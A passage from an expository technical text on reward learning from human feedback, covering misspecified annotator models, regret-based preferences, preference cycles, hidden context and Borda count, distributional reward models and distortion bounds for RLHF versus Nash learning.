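Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, also about demonstrations. They began with a result as bleak as any of Skalse and Abate's. When actions are continuous, like steering angles, then for any set of demonstrations one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This imaginary person departs from the model only at the precise actions in the dataset, in windows so narrow that their overall behaviour barely changes. Hong and colleagues considered such a person unlikely to exist, and looked for a condition that excludes them. They required the log-probability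 of each action to be a strongly curved, single-peaked function of the reward's parameters $\theta$. If a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, raising the reward of chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

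Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true parameters, $\pi^*$ is how the person acts, $\tilde\pi$ is how the model assumes they act, and $c$ measures the curvature of the likelihood. When the likelihood is sharply peaked, a small change in behaviour can't move its peak far, so a more accurate model of people guarantees a tighter bound on the error in the inferred parameters.

However, the guarantee can be loose. Hong and colleagues also bounded the right-hand divergence for a person whose discount differs from the assumed one. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.90 and 0.89, their bound is about 9, which allows the person's typical action to be thousands of times less likely under the model than in reality. The two groups' results are consistent because the error can grow in proportion to the misspecification and still be multiplied by a very large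 constant.

Hong and colleagues' experiments went better than the worst case. In three grid worlds and three versions of a game about landing a spacecraft, they gave simulated demonstrators false beliefs, short-sightedness or incomplete training, and the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the demonstrator improved. The same happened with a policy trained to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. But a reward model for language can go wrong in many more ways than these experiments allowed. The unknown reward was always a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed that perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour would determine it.

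An algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys oat milk because the cow's milk has sold out, an algorithm that assumes both were in stock would infer that the shopper dislikes cow's milk. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors. Some kinds do no harm on average, while others lead a robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Comparisons have an advantage here because the designer knows exactly which two responses the person was shown.

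Irrational choices can sometimes make a reward easier to infer. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showing that an algorithm that knows a demonstrator's bias can infer the reward better than it could from a perfect demonstrator. Bradley–Terry also benefits from annotators' errors when they reveal how much better one reply is than the other. Both benefits depend on modeling the errors correctly.

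### Judging a clip by what it could have been

Knox and colleagues proposed a rival model in which people compare clips by regret, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best available, rather than by summed reward. The delivery robot earns 10 on the last step to the door and nothing before it. With a discount of 0.9, the best return still available is 10 from the halfway point and 9 from the depot. Suppose annotators watch two one-step clips, one of the robot leaving the depot and one of it reaching the door. Annotators who judge by summed reward almost always prefer the second, which earns 10 more, while those who judge by regret have no preference, because the robot does the best thing it could in both. A clip in which the robot turns back at the halfway point has a regret of $10 - 0.9 \times 9 = 1.9$. In their 2022 grid world, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's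 choices better than summed reward did.

When people judge fragments by summed reward, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. When they judge by regret, their choices depend only on how much worse each action is than the best one available. This quantity is called the advantage, and it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. Potential shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so the choices can't determine which shaped version of the reward is the true one. That ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays fixed. But advantages come from a Q-function, so the negative theorem about new environments applies to comparisons based on regret, although it doesn't apply to those based on summed reward.

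Suppose now that people judge by regret and the engineer fits a reward model that assumes summed reward. The model learns 0 for each of the two forward steps and −1.9 for turning back, which is the advantage and not the reward. Knox and colleagues describe this mistake in their 2023 paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They found it mostly harmless, since the best action in every state still scores highest. But the free constant can cause harm. If all clips have the same length, adding 2 to the score of every step fits the data just as well. Delivering the parcel, which ends the task, then earns $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$, while shuttling forever between the depot and the halfway point earns about 11, so the robot never delivers anything. Clips that run past the end of the task would remove the problem, because the robot would then keep earning the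 extra 2 after delivery.

If a chatbot's whole response counts as one step, the regret and reward models predict the same choices. A response's regret is the best available reward minus its own reward, and that best reward is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared. The two models differ when annotators compare single turns of a longer conversation, or single steps of an agent's work, and judge them partly by what they lead to.

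If people don't match the model, one can also try to change how they answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, from the same group, reports three studies with people. The researchers showed participants the quantities that the assumed model uses, trained them to judge by that model, or reworded the question. All three interventions had significant effects. However, showing participants the regret of a clip requires a known reward, which is available in a grid world but not for an open-ended question to a chatbot. Training annotators and rewording the question would be easier to apply to chatbots.

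### Preferences that run in a circle

Regret and summed reward each assign one number to a clip, but some patterns of choice fit no set of numbers. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. A person with stable priorities can choose this way if accuracy stands out between A and B, tone between B and C, and length between C and A. Under Bradley–Terry, each 70% preference means a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ between the two clips' numbers. The gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A would then sum to 2.54, but for any set of numbers they must sum to 0.

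Training still assigns rewards to these responses. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards correctly predict each response's total number of wins. Here A, B and C each win 70% of their comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half overall, so the model gives all three the same reward. This solution is unique up to a constant added to all three rewards. The model would also give them equal rewards if annotators had chosen at random. Its loss on each comparison is 0.69, whereas a model able to predict the 70% preferences would reach 0.61.

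The tie depends on having equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. If the dataset contains twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, and the percentages stay the same, the fitted rewards become about 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B. Doubling the comparisons of B with C instead puts B on top. The policy would then learn to favour a different response, even though the annotator's preferences have not changed.

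### Annotators with limited attention

A perfectly consistent ranking in the annotator's mind can also produce choices that no reward fits, as Xing (2026) shows in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. Xing assumes that each response has a reward $R^*$ that the annotator would assign after careful thought, but that the annotator notices only part of the difference. The log-odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ are

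$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R^*_i - R^*_j),$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much attention reaches the difference (it is not the $\beta$ of the KL penalty), and $\eta_{ij}$ is a leaning that has nothing to do with merit, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair and $\eta$ is zero, Bradley–Terry recovers the careful rewards except for their scale. If $\beta$ varies between pairs, the gaps around a cycle generally fail to add up to zero, as in the circular example, and no reward fits.

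Xing's main example has careful rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Annotators pay little attention when they compare A with either rival, perhaps because A is long and its merits take work to check, and more when they compare B with C. At one setting, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so the best fit has to rank B above A. The fitted rewards are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, training would make B more than three times as likely as A, and collecting more of the same comparisons wouldn't help. If nobody had compared A with C, the fitted rewards would have been 2.4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, which is the correct order.

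Skalse and Abate's result for demonstrations thus fails for comparisons. With demonstrations, some reward can reproduce any mixture of actions, so the most frequent action still gets the highest reward. Comparing three responses in pairs gives three percentages, but the rewards have only two independent differences, so the reward model generally cannot match all three. Its best fit can then rank one response above another that most people preferred.

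A more flexible reward model would not solve the problem. Xing proves that if the leanings $\eta$ can take any value, every possible set of rewards can explain the same choices, a result similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If the leanings are all zero, the choices determine only which response in each pair is better, because a reward gap of any size in the right direction fits the choices at some level of attention. A 50–50 split may then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that nobody noticed. Low attention also makes labels less informative. Identifying the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least $3.24/(\beta\delta)^2$ comparisons, where $\beta$ is attention and $\delta$ is the reward gap. For a gap of 1 and an attention of 0.1, that is 324 comparisons, and halving the attention quadruples the number.

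Xing looked for the predicted cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed Bradley–Terry exactly. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small, at 0.0034 bits per vote, and it weakens when ties count as half a win each. Xing also acknowledges that the votes pool many people and prompts, which can create cycles even when nobody's attention lapses. The test therefore gives evidence against a single score for each chatbot, but less evidence about why the single score fails.

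Xing's other dataset concerns attention more directly. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the right answer and the size of the gap. The steepness of the choice curve varied sixfold between participants. Each choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but response times were informative. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Annotation platforms usually record response times already, and Xing suggests releasing them. No one has tested whether they would help with long written answers, where a slow choice may reflect only the length of the text.

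### Is it enough to get the order right?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to identify the good response, so its scores can be any increasing transformation of the true reward. On this view, Bradley–Terry scores can be inexact and still be useful, because they preserve the order of the responses. They also explain that Bradley–Terry assumes each response has a fixed value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias before picking the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is assumed to follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair.

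Sun and colleagues' reply is right about a large class of errors. Suppose people's choices follow some other rising curve, for instance one with occasional random clicks, but the same curve applies to every pair and annotators compare all pairs equally often. A better response then beats every rival more often than a worse one does, so it wins more in total and the fit ranks it higher. In Xing's example, the curve differs between pairs, and the fit gets the order wrong even with a fixed true reward, unlimited data and a correct majority on every pair. The reply therefore holds only if annotators pay roughly equal attention to every pair, which is least likely when one response has a flaw that is hard to see.

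Ranking answers in the correct order is also not always enough. Suppose the true reward gap between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one is 3, but annotators notice only a tenth of the difference. The fitted gap is then 0.3, and the order is still right. With a KL coefficient of 1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on the true rewards would give the wrong answer about 5% of the time, compared with about 43% for a policy trained on the fitted rewards. As with a scale that varies between prompts, no single coefficient would correct this for every pair. Correct order is more likely to be enough for a system that only picks the top-scoring answer, which is closer to the use that Sun and colleagues describe.

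### Annotators who contradict themselves

All of these models assume that a stable value underlies the annotator's choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this value often doesn't exist. They draw on sixty years of survey research, in which people regularly give opinions on matters they have never considered, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

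Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two public datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between responses. In PRISM people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. In PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 involved no real preference, 14 were opinions formed on the spot, four came from confusion about the task, and one was a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and the sorting relied on the researchers' interpretation.

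PluriHarms compared people's ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 such cases, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls received average ratings of 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's average as well as individual scores. The Bradley–Terry model can treat random changes of mind as noise, but when wording pushes many people the same way, the reward model would learn that effect as if it were a preference.

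They report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They scored each annotator by how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. They then repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. According to the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. That is 28 of the 150 prompts in total, or about 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons. Removing the inconsistent annotators would on its own flip 17 prompts, or 11%.

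The measure can also count careful annotators as inconsistent, because two prompts about privacy can differ enough in harmfulness to deserve ratings of 20 and 90. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that inconsistency biases the verdicts towards leniency, but people who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to vary. They leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Side-by-side comparisons might be steadier than scores, since someone whose use of the scale drifts from day to day may still prefer the same answer in a pair.

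### Bias on a small share of prompts

Even if annotators judge most prompts well, they may be systematically wrong about a few. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper that describes simulations but reports no results from them, asks how many comparisons it takes to correct this. A share $\alpha$ of prompts is hard, and on these the annotators' choices lean one way by a margin $\varepsilon$, so that they favour one response with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The learner must decide between two possible rewards that disagree only on the hard prompts. If $L$ is the reward at stake, then after $n$ comparisons the expected loss in the worse of the two cases is at least

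$$\frac{L}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

With 1% of prompts hard and a margin of 0.1, a learner with 1,000 comparisons must expect to lose at least a ninth of what is at stake. The exponent contains $\alpha$ because only the rare comparisons on hard prompts carry information about the question. Gaikwad then supposes that someone can flag the hard prompts in advance. The learner would then need only about 230 comparisons to reduce the loss to 1% of $L$, though finding that many hard prompts would mean looking through about 23,000 prompts.

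The second result does not follow from Gaikwad's own definitions. In one possible world, response 1 is better on the hard prompts and annotators favour it with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. In the other, response 2 is better and annotators favour it with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, so they again favour response 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The choices are the same in both worlds, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart, with or without flags. The lower bound still holds but understates the difficulty. The promised saving appears only if annotators tend to favour the better response in both worlds, in which case their errors are ordinary noise. This is the same reversed reward that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, confined to 1% of the prompts. The engineers would need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a checked fact, to find out which world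 they are in.

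## What does a reward model learn when annotators differ in ways it cannot see?

The choice models in the previous section describe a single annotator, but a reward model learns from many people's answers, which are not labeled by annotator. Even if each person has steady preferences and never errs, the pooled answers look like those of one person who chooses inconsistently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of a response $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, everything behind the judgment that the reward model cannot see. Someone with context $z$ picks the response with the higher value and tosses a coin if they tie. The comparisons then reveal only an average over contexts,

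$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties counting as half. Besides the annotator's identity, the hidden context could be the instructions they were following or the day of the week. It could also be a passing error of judgment, so one person's inconsistency fits the same definition.

Their main example is a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and most prefer other content. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information raises average utility by 1.2. But users choose the other content in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the grant information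 1.39 lower, and RLHF trains the assistant to leave it out.

### The fitted reward follows a voting rule

With two responses, the reward model gives the higher reward to the one most annotators prefer. With three or more, it can rank a response second even though a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job. Response A bluntly recommends one course, B sets out the options, and C declines to advise. Of the annotators, 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. So 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C, yet the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

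The reason is that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating a response drawn at random from the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where a response counts as beating itself half the time. A scores $(0.5+0.6+0.6)/3 = 0.57$, B scores $(0.4+0.5+1)/3 = 0.63$ and C scores $(0.4+0+0.5)/3 = 0.30$. Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues establishes that the fitted reward always puts responses in this order, if the data are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score.

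The proof extends a fact from the previous section, that the best fit reproduces each response's total number of wins. Differentiate the loss with respect to the score $r(a)$ and set the result to zero. With $\sigma$ for the logistic curve, this gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \big[\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - p(a,b)\big] = 0.$$

Adding one half to both sums, for the response compared with itself, gives $|\mathcal{A}|\cdot BC(a) = f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_{b} \sigma(t - r(b))$. Since $f$ is strictly increasing and the same for every response, one response has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a longer proof that also allows for a small penalty on large scores. The short proof comes from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), which traces the equation back to Zermelo, through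 Bradley and Terry and others who rediscovered it. Those earlier authors assumed that choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the theorem holds for any pattern of disagreement.

Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and here nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. Some people will see this as a virtue, since B is a compromise that no group strongly rejects, but critics have long complained that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones. The engineers never decided to favour compromises. Training then amplifies the preference for B, so that with equal starting probabilities and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy ends up giving B about 21 times as often as A.

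### The other responses in the sample decide the winner

If nobody had sampled C, annotators would have compared only A with B, and A would have won 60–40. Including C reverses the order of A and B because B always beats C while A sometimes loses to it, even though no one's opinion of A or B depends on C.

Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any sampling distribution, as long as the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. A response's Borda count is then its chance of beating a response drawn from that distribution. If C makes up a share $c$ of the sampled responses, A's count exceeds B's by $0.1(1-c) - 0.4c$, so A wins when $c$ is below 20% and B wins when it is above. With the same annotators, the reward model would therefore favour B if the language model often declines to advise, and A if it rarely does.

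Paraphrases have a similar effect. If we add three rewordings of B to the original three responses and sample all six equally often, C's share falls to one sixth, and A replaces B at the top because the sample contains more copies of B. This is a natural problem for RLHF because language models generate many versions of the same answer. Exact duplicates are easy to delete, but near-duplicates are harder to catch. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded region get small weights, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the rewards. The guarantee depends on a measure of distance between responses, so someone must still decide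 when two answers count as nearly the same.

Pooling the labels before training can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority vote on each pair, which turns Borda count into the Copeland rule when the panel is large. That rule ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, so A wins because it beats both rivals. If only three random annotators vote on each pair, A beats each rival 65% of the time and B still comes first. With five, A beats each rival 68% of the time and moves ahead.

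### Reasons to misreport

Voters can sometimes gain under Borda count by lying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. In the job example, if the 60% who like A best all claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would become 0.57 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.43 for B, and A would win. A would still win if only slightly more than a third of them lied.

The other 40% would rather see C than A, so they could respond by also claiming to prefer C to B. Every comparison between B and C would then favour C, which would win with a count of 0.63. The reward model would favour the refusal to advise, although every annotator truly prefers B.

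Such tactics require some knowledge of how others answer and which responses are in the sample. A contractor paid to compare unrelated pairs has little of that knowledge and little to gain. Organised users are a more plausible source of trouble when a company trains on its customers' ratings, as in the Pell Grant example.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules under which no one can gain by lying. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that each question the deployed model will face has two possible answers. For each question, they take the first answer's features minus the second's and multiply the result by the model's probability of giving the first answer minus one half. The average over questions is a list of numbers, one per feature,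 which they call the model's impact. A person's gain over a model that answers at random is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Choosing the best model for the group thus becomes a search over possible impacts, which form a convex set, and the standard tools of welfare economics apply.

Two kinds of rule pass their test. One decides each question by a vote between its two answers, so exaggerating how much one cares has no effect. The other picks an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences, which in the job example would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Both resist lying because they ignore how strongly people feel, but either would still usually leave out the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues take people's reported preferences as given and do not address how to estimate them from noisy comparisons. For that step, they credit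 Kleine Buening and others with a method that uses a median of several fitted models and is approximately proof against manipulation.

### Borda count and average utility

If annotators gave numerical ratings that matched their utilities, fitting a reward by least squares would recover the average utility of each response. Comparisons give the same ranking only under special conditions. Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues covers the case in which hidden context makes people's utilities vary around the average independently for each response, with the same distribution. A response with a higher average then beats each rival more often than a response with a lower average does, so it has a higher Borda count. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions vary much more about the grant than about other content.

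A reward model can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair. In a counterexample from the paper, 60% of people value response $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value $b$ at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values $c$ at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $c$. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the reward model puts $b$ first.

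No other algorithm can solve the problem in general, as Theorem 3.4 shows with two responses. Suppose $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, $b$ is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between $a$ and $b$, so an algorithm must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

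The theorem assumes that annotators never err. When they do, their errors reveal how much each person prefers one response to another, but pooling their comparisons destroys most of that information. In an example adapted from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of people value an option at 1 point more than the alternative and 30% value it at 10 points less. If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, the option wins 51% of comparisons, though its average value is 2.3 points below the alternative's. It would also win 51% if everyone preferred it by 0.05 points. Halpern and colleagues observe that this ambiguity arises for every choice curve that is not a straight line.

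Borda count has a second formula that shows what happens to strong preferences. It equals the average, over hidden contexts, of a response's percentile among all responses:

$$BC(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big],$$

where $F_z(v)$ is the share of responses that someone with context $z$ values below $v$, with ties counting half. A student who desperately needs the grant can do no more than place it at the top of the list. Aouad and colleagues find something similar when utilities are weighted sums of features and the feature differences are normally distributed. The fitted reward is then a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the variance of their choices, so decisive people get smaller weights. They conclude that people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit. Their formula actually implies a cap. The weight shrinks in inverse proportion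 to the strength of the preference, so a person who cares a thousand times as much as another has a limited influence, but not a vanishing one.

Whether that cap is a fault depends on whether average utility is the right goal. The standard argument for that goal is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which both Aouad and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues invoke. If society's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities.

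The objection to averaging is that a few people with extreme preferences can dominate the result. If one person in a thousand values a response at 10,000 and everyone else values it at −9, the average is positive. Siththaranjan and colleagues agree, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't answer the objection, because it leaves the weights open. Limiting each person's utility addresses it better. If the grant information is worth 1, the maximum, to the 20% with low incomes and −0.1 to the other 80%, the average still favours including it by 0.12, but one extreme person in a thousand can no longer outweigh everyone else. But someone has to choose each person's limits and scale, which can't be determined from comparisons. Asking people how strongly they feel would reward those who exaggerate.

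### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting where hidden context matters, rather than trying to recover average utility. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. The spread of the distribution represents disagreement, so it would remain even with unlimited data.

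One variant has two outputs, a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, and treats the score as normally distributed. When an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means 1 apart and both standard deviations at 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will prefer $a$. With standard deviations of 2 it predicts 64%. The other variant, called categorical, has ten outputs, which are the probabilities $q_i$ of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Its loss is

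$$-\log \sum_{i,j} q_i(a)\,q_j(b)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if score $i$ is higher than score $j$, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise.

To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, they adapt the $r^2$ of ordinary regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}.$$

A value near 1 means the visible text accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, and a lower value means hidden context accounts for more of the variation.

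Two features of the method limit what we can conclude from these numbers. First, the losses treat the scores of $a$ and $b$ as independent draws, although the same annotator judged both, so the fitted spread need not match the real spread of opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not settle when the two match. Second, comparisons do not determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, and these constants affect the variance of $\mu$ across a dataset. $r^2$ therefore depends partly on how the network happens to generalise between prompts.

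The first test of the method used synthetic data. Each response was a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's value was the number itself. Above 0.8, its value was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average value is therefore always the number itself, so 0.9 has a higher average value than 0.7. By the percentile formula, however, the Borda count is 0.5 for 0.9 and 0.8 for 0.7. The ordinary reward model's scores closely followed Borda count, and the distributional models predicted wide spreads above 0.8, where the hidden variable affected the value.

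The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The objective is hidden context if a single reward model learns from both sets. But in the original data the prompts revealed the objective, because the helpfulness set was mostly harmless questions and the harmlessness set was mostly attempts to elicit harm. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time.

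They then fitted reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one, taken from ChatGPT and Claude. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the harmful response higher. On ordinary prompts, they also measured how often each model picked the response annotators had found more helpful.

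| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

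A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher more than half the time, because a refusal is rarely helpful. Adding harmlessness labels lowered the rate to 25.1%. The distributional models did slightly worse when the researchers ranked responses by average score. They improved with a risk-averse ranking, which used the 1st percentile of each response's score distribution. For a request about tools for cutting down a stop sign, both the standard model and the average score of a distributional model ranked the harmful answer above the refusal. The harmful answer's distribution was also wider, so its 1st percentile fell below the refusal's.

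As intended, $r^2$ was lower on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels than on either set alone. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is a drop from 47 harmful choices to 25 across 187 pairs, a sizeable gain on a small test. The mean-and-variance model's drop from 47 to 38 is less convincing. The researchers also created the conflict by relabelling the data, so the result shows that the method can find a disagreement already known to exist. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them. Training a chatbot favours responses that score highly, and these might include harmful responses with narrow spreads that do not appear in a fixed set of 187 pairs.

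Risk aversion also gives more weight to whichever annotators or objectives score a response low. This works for jailbreaks because the hidden objective that gives the low score is the one worth protecting. In the Pell Grant example, it would make things worse. Most users slightly dislike the information, so the lower end of its score distribution is below that of other content, and a risk-averse reward model would leave the information out even if its average score were higher.

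### How much can pooled comparisons cost?

No algorithm can always find the response with the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far short a method can fall by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They limit utilities to between 0 and 1 and assume that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with consistency $b$, so an annotator whose utilities for two responses differ by 1 picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-b})$.

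Take $b = 5$, which makes that probability 99.3%. If 19% of users value the grant information at 1 and other content at 0, while 81% value other content at 0.1 and the grant at 0, then the grant information wins 49.5% of comparisons. RLHF without a KL penalty would drop it, although its average utility is 0.19 and the alternative's is 0.081. The ratio is about 2.3. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each annotator makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

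$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

or about 2.5 at $b=5$. The bound grows with $b$ because more decisive annotators reveal less about how much they care.

For large $b$, RLHF's worst-case distortion lies between $b$ and some multiple of $b^2$, and is at least twice the unavoidable minimum. When training must keep the policy within a fixed KL distance of its starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially in $b$, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion.

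Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative introduced by Munos and others, stays at about $b/2$ in all these settings. It learns the probability that people prefer one response to another, rather than a score for each response, and looks for a policy whose responses no other policy's would beat on average. In the job example, that policy always gives A. If three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each response beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other, so the policy gives each a third of the time.

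Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, under general preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This can't be true for every number of responses, because with three responses and rankings drawn at random, the probability of a cycle levels off near 9%. It is more plausible for the huge number of responses a language model can give.

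The distortion bounds are for the worst-case population, one prompt at a time, with unlimited data. They show that Nash learning has the better guarantee, but not how much average utility RLHF loses with real users.

### Choosing a different rule

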